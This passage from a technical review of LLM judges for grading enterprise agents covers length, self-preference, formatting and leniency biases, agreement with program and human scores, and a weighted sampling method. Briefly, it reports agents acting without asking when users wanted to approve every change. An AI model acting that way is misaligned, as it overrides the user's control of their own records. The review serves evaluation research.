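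*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on length bias when judges grade single answers against a reference. Six configurations of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, most of which had an official answer, and the same six graded all the answers. Configurations that wrote longer answers did not earn higher scores than the others, although within a question, longer answers did score higher, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7. The within-question correlations alone are therefore not good evidence of a strong length bias.

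*NoeVera* (2026) reports a similar result for agent systems. Two judges scored each response against a written rubric, and the researchers estimated what every system would have scored at a common length of 1,240 words. The adjustment was below 0.01 and changed no ranking. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) likewise found that judges differed from human raters mainly in strictness, not in how much they rewarded length.

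*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a counterexample from medicine, an experiment in which some judges gave long responses high scores even when the responses belonged to unrelated questions. The small length effect therefore seems to carry over to single answers when the judge has a specific reference or rubric. None of these studies used short workplace answers like those in EnterpriseBench, so an evaluator still has to test the judge on the agents' own output.

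### Why length separates the judge from F1

F1 penalises extra words, so it can rank a terse agent and a wordy agent in the opposite order from an LLM judge, even if the judge has no length bias. In the earlier leave example, the gold answer is "18 days". A terse agent replies "18 days" when it is right and "16 days" when it is wrong. A wordy agent puts the same figures in the eleven-word sentence from that example.

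| Agent | Answers that are correct | Mean token F1 | Unbiased judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Wordy | 70% | 0.26 | 0.70 |

The judge ranks the agents correctly, and F1 does not. If the judge also passed a tenth of the wordy agent's wrong answers, that agent's pass rate would rise only from 0.70 to 0.73. F1's penalty accounts for almost all of the gap in this example, so a large gap does not prove that the judge rewards padding.

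*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) shows the same effect in real results. GPT-5, instructed to be lenient about elaboration, scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against the gold answer. Its scores were consistently higher than F1 but ranked the experimental conditions in the same order. On answerable questions, the difference between giving a model the whole document and giving it retrieved passages was larger with the judge than with F1. The paper attributes this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which tend to elaborate on yes-or-no answers, something F1 penalised but the judge did not.

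To test a judge for length bias on single answers, an evaluator can take 50 correct and 50 wrong replies and write a padded version of each without changing any facts. The judge grades all 200 texts separately. If padding turns more fails into passes than passes into fails, the judge rewards length. Six changed verdicts, all in the same direction, would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

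If a sample of answers has human scores, another option is to subtract each human score from the judge's score and fit a line to the difference against answer length, as in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on judge ratings. An upward slope means that the judge rewards length more than people do. Asking the agent for short and long answers is a weaker test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) did this with two models, and acknowledges that the instruction changed the content as well as the length.

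### The judge's own model family

Judges sometimes favour answers from their own model or a related one. One explanation is that judges prefer text they can easily predict, which tends to include their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues found this preference for predictable, or low-perplexity, text in 2024. In the same year, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked the bias to a judge's ability to recognise its own output.

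The difficulty in measuring it is that a model may rank its own answers first because they are the best. Ansari and colleagues avoid this by holding the answer fixed. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing the authors' names. The measure is

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge

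Every judge favoured its own answers, ranking them higher than the other judges did by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Showing the authors' names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding names does not remove it. Without human grades, the difference in rankings doesn't show whether the judge or the others are right.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges against a firmer standard, using requirements that a program can check, such as an instruction to write without commas. Among answers that failed a requirement, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1 if there is no self-preference.

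The ratios for 12 judges on these simple writing instructions ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1. On programming tasks, where the judge had to decide whether code would pass a set of tests, most judges' ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's reached 20. GPT-5's ratio is based on few errors, since its verdicts were right 97% of the time. It may also be high because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code is likely to miss the same mistake when checking it. Self-preference was much weaker in single-answer grading than in pairwise comparison.

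In *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents investigate the disk of a hacked server and write reports on what happened and how to fix it. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded reports from 23 models on 280 checkpoints. Each pair of judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of checkpoints. The GPT judge was the strictest, but no judge gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family.

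That result is reassuring for agent work, but the comparison has limits. Wang and colleagues compare each judge with the average of all three, including itself, which makes any favouritism look a third smaller than it would against the average of the other two. Their published comparison also covers only one representative model from each family, not all 23 models. The detailed checkpoints may have reduced favouritism by leaving less to the judge's discretion. Lin also found no same-family preference when LLM judges graded exam answers against a rubric.

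*GAUGE* (2026) found favouritism in a test of agents that carry out tasks for simulated users. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the margin was 0.75 points larger than for other agents. The favouritism did not change the agents' ranking. In *K-Bench* (2026), a set of real requests to scientific agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of three judges to rank itself first. It scored Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while the other two judges scored that model at 8.15 and 8.29.

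The *GAUGE* method is practical because it needs only a second judge from a model family with no agents in the test. For each agent, the evaluator subtracts the second judge's average score from the main judge's, then compares the differences for agents from the main judge's family with those for all other agents. This removes the effects of the main judge's general strictness and of any real difference in quality reflected in both judges' scores.

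EnterpriseBench allows a rough version of this test because Gemini graded the agents and none of them ran on a Gemini model. Under ReAct planning, GPT-4 scored the two o1-mini agents 0.04 and 0.03 lower than Gemini did, and the Claude agent in LangChain 0.02 lower. These scores show no sign that GPT-4 favours OpenAI's o1-mini over Claude, but three agents are far too few to rule it out. A bias towards OpenAI models would not easily explain the change of winner either, because GPT-4o and o1-mini both come from OpenAI.

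Small samples are a common weakness in this test. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of Indonesian nutrition questions, GPT-4o-mini gave its own provider's systems an extra 0.125 rubric points compared with Claude Haiku 4.5. With only four such systems, the researchers could not distinguish this difference from zero. An evaluator with several judges and thousands of verdicts can use a regression instead. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, estimates how judging a model from the same family affects verdicts, controlling for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. It finds that judges are modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

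If a judge favours answers from models related to it, its scores can diverge from F1 when it is related to some agents but not others. F1 ignores who wrote an answer, but it can still favour a model that helped write the gold answers, and GPT-4o helped write those for EnterpriseBench.

### Confident tone and tidy formatting

A judge that can't check a fact may rely on signs that usually accompany good work, such as a confident tone, a cited source or neat headings. Early studies of these effects include Wu and Aji's *Style over Substance* and a 2024 paper by Koo and colleagues on six cognitive biases, among them a bandwagon effect.

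The clearest new figures are on formatting. Soumik gave judges two versions of the same answer, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings and bullet points. On the scale from -1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who saw 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The difference is large, although the human figure comes from only two annotators.

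Grading answers one at a time instead of in pairs probably makes an LLM judge less susceptible to distracting features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers distracting features that a judge favors. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

These studies provide little evidence about the effect of confidence on its own, so an evaluator concerned about it needs a separate test. The evaluator can rewrite wrong replies in a confident tone and add an invented source, so that "16 days" becomes "According to the HR database, the confirmed total is 16 days." A judge with the gold answer "18 days" should fail both versions. Any rise in the pass rate after rewriting measures the bias. To test for formatting bias, the evaluator can strip the markdown from a sample of answers and have the judge grade them again.

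Polish can also widen the gap with F1, because headings, hedges and citations add words.

### Leniency

A lenient judge passes answers that a careful person would fail. This can happen when the rubric is loosely worded, or when there is no gold answer and the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. When Lin removed the official answers and the scoring criteria, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) also notes that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

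LLM judges can score too high or too low. In *IndoNutriQA*, the GPT-4o-mini judge scored answers from other providers' systems 0.186 rubric points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In the essay study, models tended to give lower scores than human raters did.

A judge's leniency affects the ranking of agents only if it varies between them, which it does in practice. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 Flash check the same answers for important facts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored every model lower, by 0.12 for some and 0.20 for another. Switching judges could therefore reverse the order of two agents whose scores differ by less than 0.08. The largest gap was for GPT-6 Luna, which belongs to the same family as the stricter judge, whereas self-preference would have raised its score.

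A simple check is to have the judge grade answers whose correct grade is already known. Lin included a sheet of official answers and an empty sheet among those to be graded. The official answers earned 99% of full marks on average, and the empty sheet scored zero all 432 times. Both are easy cases, so adding near misses would also help, such as a ticket number with two digits swapped or a list with one item left out. The share of near misses that the judge passes directly measures its leniency.

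### Prompt wording

Two prompts that mean the same to a person can produce different grades. Stureborg and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges were inconsistent when the prompt or the temperature changed. In the earlier LoCoMo comparison, a different memory system ranked first under one of the three judge prompts.

An instruction that helps one judge can have no effect on another or make it worse. On MT-Bench, Soumik raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 65.2% by asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement rose only from 66.0% to 66.2% with the same instruction. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, adding a five-part rubric lowered Llama 3.3 70B's agreement from 66.5% to 58.5% but did not change Claude Sonnet 4's.

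*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests three prompt changes that should not change a grade: listing the scores from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, and changing the score attached to the reference answer. An evaluator can also paraphrase the main instruction in two or three ways, then grade a few hundred answers with each version of the prompt and rank the agents each time. If two agents swap places between versions, the judge's scores don't show which one is better.

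### What the remedies fix

Swapping the order of two answers and keeping only consistent verdicts removes a judge's preference for one position. It doubles the number of judge calls and can turn correct verdicts into ties. In Soumik's tests, swapping raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 4.7 points, but on LLMBar it lowered the agreement of all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Swapping barely changed the preference for markdown.

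For single answers, the equivalent is to shuffle the order of the score descriptions and average the grades. Xu and colleagues found that this improved agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges. Three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten. A judge that shows no order effect in a small test doesn't need the extra calls.

Using several judges reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different model families. Accuracy stayed the same or rose for every member, and self-preference fell. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of model families. Averaging their scores also evens out differences in strictness, provided every judge grades every agent.

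A panel can't correct an error that its members share. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown, so a majority vote of the five would favor markdown too. If the gold answer omits a valid item, every judge that relies on it may mark down a correct answer.

Choosing a judge from a model family with no agents in the test removes the most direct form of self-preference. Excluding only the tested models is not enough, because a judge may also favor other models in its family. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. A judge from an outside family can still reward length or formatting, and it may be stricter or more lenient than the judge it replaces.

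None of these remedies changes how F1 scores a long answer. If wordiness caused the disagreement, a better judge's scores will still disagree with F1 until the evaluator extracts the final answers and scores those.

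## How closely judges match programs and people on agent work

Most of the bias tests above used chat answers, but an agent's output can also be a plan of tool calls, a slide deck or a long conversation with a client. A judge may grade some of these well and others badly. Older agent benchmarks rarely separated these kinds of output. ToolLLM, which used ChatGPT to judge sequences of tool calls, reported a single figure of 87.1% agreement with people, according to Verma and colleagues. Their benchmark, AgentJudgeBench, breaks agreement down by type of error, difficulty and whether the judge sees a reference.

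### A program as the yardstick

AgentJudgeBench has 3,808 synthetic records in 15 enterprise domains, such as IT service management and contract management. Each record has an employee's request, 8 to 19 available tools and a reference plan of two to five tool calls. The request comes in easy, medium and hard versions. The hard version is vaguer, but the reference plan stays the same. Five agent models, from the small SmolLM3 3B to GPT-5.4, wrote plans without running any tools. A program and six general-purpose judges then scored every plan on four metrics.

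The program calculates them as follows:

- tool selection = 1 − (missing tools + extra tools) / tools in the reference, with a minimum of 0
- parameter structure = the average over the agent's calls, where a call scores 1 if its argument names match the reference exactly, 0.5 if it has all of them plus extras, and 0 if any is missing or the tool is not in the reference
- sequence accuracy = the share of positions in the reference plan at which the agent calls the same tool
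- query coverage = the share of reference tools that the agent calls at any point

The judges give each metric 0, 0.5 or 1. Their alignment with the program is

alignment = 100 × average of (1 − |program's score − judge's score|)

taken over the four metrics and all the records. A judge that reproduces every one of the program's scores gets 100%.

In one record, a customer asks whether a $184.73 purchase looks unusual. The reference plan checks the time of purchase, then the amount, and then combines the results. Llama 3.3 70B checked the amount first. The program gave it 0.33 for sequence accuracy, because only the third call was in the expected position, and 1 on the other three metrics. The judge, QwQ-32B, gave it 1 on all four, so their alignment was 83.3%. The first two checks don't depend on each other, so the judge's score is at least as reasonable as the program's.

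No metric covers argument values, and the judges' prompts exclude them from scoring. An agent that planned to e-mail the right document to the wrong person could therefore get full marks from both the metrics and the judges. High alignment is evidence that a judge can check a plan's structure, but not that it can assess whether the plan would do what the employee wanted.

### Difficulty and the score to beat

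An alignment of 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that gave every plan full marks would also score far above 50%, the result that Verma and colleagues expect from a judge whose verdicts are independent of the program's. Under the alignment formula, the full-marks judge's alignment would equal the average score that the program gave the agents. The table includes this hypothetical judge. All figures are averages over the five agent models, calculated from the published results.

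| Judge | Easy, with reference | Easy, without | Hard, with reference | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 92.3 | 90.6 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4 | 90.4 | 82.7 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4 | 91.0 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.5 | 89.6 | 80.9 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 90.7 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Full marks for every plan | 88.9 | 88.9 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
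| Prometheus 2 | 62.6 | 65.3 | 58.1 | 60.2 |

The full-marks row could be off by a point or so, because the paper averages the agents' scores over types of workflow rather than over records. Even so, on hard requests without a reference, the six general judges score only about two to four points above that row. They gain nothing on Llama 3.3 70B's hard plans, where their alignment is between 83.3% and 84.6% and full marks for every plan would have scored about 84.5%.

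Verma and colleagues describe the result on hard requests as a ceiling. They report that, without a reference, alignment is between 77% and 82% for all six judges on four of the five agent models, regardless of the judge's size. Their detailed figures vary more, from 69.0% for one judge on SmolLM3's plans to 84.6% for two judges on Llama 3.3 70B's. For any one agent model, though, the judges are within about four points of one another, so the choice of judge matters little here. Alignment mostly follows how many mistakes the agent made.

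From easy to hard requests, the six judges' average alignment falls by 8.0 points with a reference and by 11.9 points without one, so the paper reports that it falls about 1.5 times as fast without a reference. The alignment of a judge that gave every plan full marks would have fallen by 13.4 points. Agents make more mistakes when a request is vague, and judges without a reference seem to keep passing most of the agents' plans.

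The prompt encourages this by telling the judges to start from 1 and deduct only for clear faults. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to 0.5, alignment on hard requests rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3's plans and 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B's. For the other three agent models, it rose by at most 1.0 point. A lenient default lowers alignment most when the agents are weak, which is also when a team most needs the judge to find faults.

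Anyone with a set of answers checked by a program or a person can compare a judge's agreement with the agreement from simply passing every answer. If 85% of an agent's answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 85% of the time, so a reported agreement of 86% gives almost no information about whether the judge can spot an error.

### What a reference plan changes

The reference lowered the overall alignment of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the section on rubrics described. The table shows that most of the loss was on easy requests. On hard requests, the reference raised GPT-5.4's average by about a point and lowered Gemini's by less than one. QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B gained more than four points each on hard requests, so a reference helps most where judges are otherwise weakest.

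Adding a reference lowered Gemini's alignment mainly in sequence accuracy, from 80.4% to 64.2%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to over-anchoring on the reference, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with how alignment was measured. The program also penalises any departure from the reference order, so a judge that over-anchored should have agreed with it more.

Their published examples show a different error, excess leniency. In one, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the resulting shelf life, but the agent's plan includes no call for the shelf life. When Gemini could see the reference, it gave the sequence full marks. Without the reference, it gave 0.5, which is closer to the program's 0.67, but for the wrong reason. Such leniency can't explain most of the drop, because giving every plan full marks would apparently earn about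 80% on this metric. To reach 64.2%, Gemini must often have scored sequences lower than the program did.

The wrong-reference test described earlier suggests a looser kind of anchoring. On Llama 3.3 70B's hard plans, as on its medium ones, Gemini's alignment was the same with the right and the wrong reference (78.9%) and higher with none (84.6%). If Gemini had compared the plans closely with the wrong reference, it would have failed nearly all of them and its alignment would have fallen sharply. Having any reference at all seems to have made it stricter. QwQ-32B's result with the wrong reference was within 0.2 points of its result with none, which suggests that it identified the reference as irrelevant and ignored it.

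Two details weaken even this reading. In the main results, Gemini's figure for those same hard plans with the right reference is 82.2%, not 78.9%, and the higher figure would have made the right reference clearly better than the wrong one. The two prompts also differ in more than the reference. The prompt without a reference instructs the judge to accept any tool that plausibly helps, and it uses "must" where the other uses "should" in the instruction that scores default to 1, so some of the apparent effect of the reference may come from the wording.

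An evaluator can avoid that problem by keeping the instructions identical and only adding or removing the reference. The wrong-reference test, which shuffles the gold answers between tasks, is also worth copying. It takes a few hundred extra calls, and if the grades barely change, the judge is not using the gold answers.

### Prometheus 2 on tool calls

Prometheus 2 did much worse than the general judges. Its alignment was between 57% and 69% for every combination of agent model and difficulty, with or without the reference, well below the average for a judge that gives every plan full marks. Its agreement with the other judges was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.07, compared with a mean of 0.42 among the six general judges with a reference.

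Prometheus 2's weakness varied by metric. With a reference, it reached 71.6% on tool selection, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B's 70.7%. On parameter structure it reached only 43.5%, while the general judges reached between 86.5% and 90.0%. This metric requires the judge to compare lists of argument names, which are quite unlike the chat responses Kim and colleagues trained the model on. The reference answer had improved Prometheus 2's grades on chat, but here it lowered the model's alignment in all fifteen combinations.

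Part of the gap may come from the set-up. Prometheus 2 can apply only one rubric at a time, so Verma and colleagues called it four times per plan, using its own template and a scale of 1 to 5. They merged the four grades into the format used for the other judges. If a grade of 4 became 0.5, for example, a perfect plan graded 4 on one metric would get an alignment of 50% on that metric. The template also lacks the general prompt's long list of things to ignore, such as placeholder values. A better conversion and a fuller rubric might close some of the gap, but the gap is large, with kappa near zero.

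On this evidence, Prometheus 2 is unsuitable for grading plans of tool calls. The evidence applies less to short factual replies, such as the answer to the leave question, because there the judge compares one sentence with another. Prometheus 2 may still be worth testing on those.

### How good the yardstick is

The program is a fairly good substitute for a human scorer, but it was only lightly checked. One annotator per record reviewed the program's scores on 120 hard records and agreed with 92.7% of the 480 scores. Agreement was 97.5% on sequence accuracy and 98.3% on query coverage, but only 82.5% on parameter structure. In about 16 of the 21 disagreements over parameters, the agent had added an argument that the tool allows but the reference plan leaves out. The program marked these calls down, but the annotators accepted them.

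The annotators saw the program's score before agreeing or disagreeing, which tends to raise agreement. Only one person annotated each record, so the rate at which two people would have disagreed is unknown.

Verma and colleagues then re-ranked the judges using the human corrections. GPT-OSS-120B came first at 79.4%, while QwQ-32B, which ranks first on agreement with the program, fell to third at 74.3%. They recommend GPT-OSS-120B when agreement with people matters most, but the figures behind that advice are inconsistent. The annotators disputed 35 of the 480 scores, and under the published formula, replacing 35 scores can change a judge's alignment by at most 7.3 points. Four of the six judges fell by more than that, and Gemini fell by 10.2. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the new ranking is a weak reason to prefer one judge.

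The reference plans also have problems. Three language models checked a sample of the rewritten requests, and for 23% of the hard ones, at least one model flagged the original plan as possibly no longer the right answer. Some apparent judging errors on hard requests may therefore be reasonable verdicts on requests whose meaning changed in the rewriting. On easy requests, the program scored GPT-5.4's own plans at 82.0%, below the 89.3% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because a stronger model more often finds a valid plan that differs from the reference.

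The records are synthetic, and no agent saw the result of a call before choosing the next one. Real agents recover from errors and change course, so judging a full transcript is a different task from judging a plan.

### Checks against people on documents and conversations

Two enterprise benchmarks from 2026 compare judges with people on finished work. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 852 tasks built from real sessions in which employees of an AI start-up used an agent. Programs check basic requirements, such as whether the agent delivered the right type of file and whether the file opens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then grades the content for accuracy, relevance, depth, usefulness and communication. It receives text outputs as text, and slides, web pages and spreadsheets as images.

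People graded 48 of these outputs, half text and half visual. On text, the judge's average score (0.504) was close to people's (0.476), and the rank correlation was 0.79. On visual outputs, the judge averaged 0.492 and people averaged 0.666, with a rank correlation of −0.26. With only 24 visual cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2, so this result doesn't show that the judge prefers what people dislike, though even 0.2 would be poor agreement.

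A second judge would not have revealed the problem. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's scores for the same kind of visual output had a rank correlation of 0.866 with Sonnet's over 1,428 cases, yet they found no agreement between judge and people. Both judges' scores may depend on features of the rendered pages that matter little to an employee who has to use the file. Or the 1,428 cases may have included many obviously broken files, on which any two judges would agree, while the 24 audited ones were closer in quality.

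The best result comes from the other EnterpriseBench, Yang and colleagues' set of business decisions and simulations. In its consulting task, a language model plays the interviewer in a simulated case interview. The agent receives a business problem, asks the interviewer for missing facts and makes a recommendation. A judge from a different model family than the agent grades the transcript on structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication. In a first check on 20 cases, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores, but people graded more strictly, especially on quantitative reasoning and communication.

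Yang and colleagues then had three annotators grade each of 500 transcripts, from 100 cases and five agent methods. The correlation between judge and human scores rose to 0.887, close to the expected maximum of about 0.94. Even a perfect judge would not be expected to exceed that maximum, because the annotators' averaged scores had a reliability of 0.892, where 1 would mean no noise.

The absolute scores warrant more caution. The judge was within one point of the human score on 85.0% of transcripts, but one point is large compared with the differences between methods. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agents' model, the nine methods' average scores range from 6.38 to 8.28, and the top two are 0.28 points apart. A slight bias in the judge toward one method's style of conversation could reverse the order of those two.

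The consulting judge had an easier task than the visual judge in several ways. The text contained everything it needed, including the facts of the case, and its rubric listed four separate qualities. Slides and spreadsheets lose information when they are converted to images. For example, a judge given an image of a spreadsheet can't read the formulas or easily check a total. For spreadsheets, a program that reads the cells is a better first check than a visual grade, though people should still assess the layout.

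### Two judges compared with each other

Human grading is expensive, so many teams compare two LLM judges instead. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Microsoft benchmark of 251 finance questions. Some questions are about customers' balances and invoices in a company's accounting system, some are about public companies' results, and some require a company profile. GPT-5.2 is the main judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers of one agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

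The two judges' rank correlation was 0.944 on the accuracy of answers from the accounting system and −0.056 on the citations in answers about public companies. The negative correlation is probably not a concern, because both judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, with averages of about 0.99, so the ranking depends on a few tiny deductions. On citations in company profiles, GPT-5.2 gave all 25 answers the same score, so the correlation was undefined. Evaluators should check the spread of the scores before interpreting a low correlation. If the scores barely vary, the criterion can't separate agents, and a stricter criterion would be more useful than a better judge.

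The judges' accuracy scores correlated highly because both judges had the correct figure from the accounting system and only needed to compare it with the answer. Correlations were lower for the clarity, recency and relevance of company profiles, from −0.03 to 0.29, partly because those scores were bunched together. GPT-5.2 was generally the stricter judge, and on clarity it scored answers 0.10 to 0.13 lower than Opus did. That difference is larger than some of the gaps between agents in the main results, so scores from the two judges should not appear in the same ranking.

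Pauli and colleagues had a second judge grade only one agent, so their comparison can't establish their conclusion that the ranking of agents is robust to the choice of judge. It does show that the first judge's strictness explains little of that agent's low accuracy. Correcting for the difference between the judges would raise the agent's score from 0.41 to about 0.45, still far below the leading agent's 0.77.

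*Foundations of Proactive Agents* provides data for comparing rankings. Its test environment, Proactivity-Gym, simulates several days of a user's work and scores agents that offer help before the user asks. The Qwen and Gemini judges described earlier graded 23 combinations of model and harness, each over 90 runs. Gemini's average score for how completely agents did their work was almost twice Qwen's (0.345 to 0.179), though the two judges' scores on individual runs had a correlation of 0.892.

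The two judges, Qwen and Gemini, differed more on a yes-or-no question. Each scenario includes a moment when two tasks compete for the user's time, and the agent should deal with the urgent one and explicitly postpone the other. Qwen passed 12.5% of runs and Gemini 7.9%. They gave the same verdict on 89.7% of runs, but in most of those both failed the agent, and kappa was only 0.44. When scores were averaged by combination, the correlation between the judges was 0.950 on this question and 0.993 on the overall task score.

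Averaging cancels out many of the disagreements over single runs, but two features of the test make the agreement look better than it would if the agents were closely matched. Part of the task score comes from rule-based checks that are identical for both judges. The agents' task scores also range from about 14 to 67 out of 100, which makes the agents easy to rank.

The judges also rated how far a user would trust each agent. They gave Claude Opus 5 scores of 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for technical competence, even though it had chosen the user's preferred level of independence on only 52.4% of tasks. An agent can get this wrong by acting without asking when the user wants to approve every change, or by asking when the user has already delegated the job. In a separate study, 30 people read logs of agents whose work was always correct. Their trust was on average 1.86 points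 out of 5 lower when an agent ignored the user's preference than when it respected it. The comparison is indirect because the participants and the judges rated different runs, but it suggests that both judges gave too much weight to good work and too little to how much independence the user wanted.

For an enterprise agent, permission can matter more than the quality of the work. A program can usually check the log for whether the agent got approval before changing a record, so the judge doesn't have to weigh approval against everything else.

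### When to rely on a judge

A judge is most dependable when the output is text, the rubric is specific and the judge has the correct facts. Its average scores can then rank agents that differ clearly, and a modest human check can confirm that the judge is working. Individual grades need more care, particularly when they are used to decide whether a piece of work can go to a customer.

Visual files, such as slides, need human grades until the judge's grades have matched people's on a sample of the same kind of file. Agreement on the agent's e-mails doesn't show that the judge can grade slides reliably.

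For plans of tool calls, the judges' alignment depends on the structure of the workflow as well as the difficulty of the request. With a reference, alignment was about 92% to 94% when one step led to several independent ones, since a judge can check each branch separately, but 80% to 88% when a later step had to combine the results of several earlier ones. A program can check a plan more cheaply and consistently than a judge when only one plan is valid, but when several are valid, a judge can recognise alternatives that the program would reject, as with the $184.73 purchase.

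Judges are weakest on hard requests without a reference answer, and adding more judges doesn't fix this. When Verma and colleagues combined all six judges, alignment on those requests was 79.5%, against 79.8% for the best single judge, because the judges tended to miss the same faults. The money is better spent on writing reference answers for the hard tasks or having people grade them. A team that can afford references for only some tasks should start with the vaguest requests.

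## Finding out which score is wrong and correcting it

When token F1 and an LLM judge disagree about an agent, people have to read a sample of its answers to find out which score is wrong. A second LLM judge can't determine this, because it may share the first one's faults. A sample is enough as long as the evaluator chooses it carefully and weights the results.

### The disagreement table

The procedure for one agent has six steps:

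1. Convert both scores to pass or fail, using marks chosen in advance, such as an F1 of at least 0.5 and a rubric grade of at least 4.
2. Count the outputs in each of the four cells: both scores pass, only the judge passes, only F1 passes, and both fail.
3. Draw a random sample from every cell, including the two where the scores agree.
4. Have people mark each sampled output correct or incorrect without seeing either score or the agent's name.
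5. Compare the marks with the scores, and sort the errors by cause.
6. Weight each cell's results by the number of outputs in the cell.

Two scores can agree and both be wrong, for example when a list with a missing item gets a passing score on both. Step 3 is easy to skip because only the disagreements look suspicious, but an evaluator who labels only the disputed outputs will miss these errors.

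In this invented example, an agent has 500 outputs and people label 30 from each cell.

| Cell | Outputs | Labelled | Marked correct | Estimated correct in cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 100 | 30 | 24 | 80 |
| Only the judge passes | 120 | 30 | 21 | 84 |
| Only F1 passes | 40 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Both fail | 240 | 30 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 500 | 120 | 52 | 180 |

F1 passes 140 of the 500 outputs (0.28), and the judge passes 220 (0.44). The estimated true accuracy is 180/500 (0.36), so F1 is 8 points too low and the judge is 8 points too high. Without weighting, accuracy would be estimated at 52/120 (0.43), and the judge would seem almost exactly right. The unweighted figure is too high because the sample underrepresents the large cell of outputs that both scores fail.

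The judge is much more accurate than F1 on individual outputs, although their pass rates are equally far from the true pass rate. According to the weighted estimates, the judge is right on 428 of the 500 outputs, compared with 356 for F1.

The 95% interval for these 500 outputs is about 0.36 ± 0.05. With a simple random sample of 120, the margin would have been about ±0.075. The estimate is least certain in the bottom cell, where one correct answer among 30 labeled outputs scales up to 8 among 240, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 40. It would have been better to label about a dozen outputs from the smallest cell and use the remaining labels on the larger ones.

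Banerjee and colleagues used a similar sample to check the judge that grades agents' replies in CRM-Agent-Bench. They drew 108 replies, 12 from each business domain, and included many that the judge had failed. Two people rated each reply without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. The raters agreed on 96 replies, and the judge matched them on 92 of those. The judge had failed the other four, which both raters passed. Banerjee and colleagues point out that 92 out of 96 is not the judge's accuracy on the benchmark, because the sample over-represents failures. Estimating that accuracy would require the weighting in step 6.

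An evaluator comparing agents needs a separate table for each one, preferably built from the same tasks, because a pooled table can't show whether the errors fall mainly on one agent.

### Sorting the errors

When the two scores disagree, one of them must be wrong. The example therefore has 60 labelled outputs with one wrong score, plus seven where both are wrong. These outputs might sort as follows.

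| Cause | Labelled outputs | Estimated outputs, of 500 | Score at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy but right | 19 | 76 | F1 |
| Lenient judge | 9 | 36 | Judge |
| Partial answer passed | 12 | 24 | F1 always, judge in 4 of the 12 |
| Faulty gold answer | 5 | 23 | F1 always, judge in 3 of the 5 |
| Near-miss value | 16 | 21 | F1 |
| Judge too strict | 6 | 8 | Judge |

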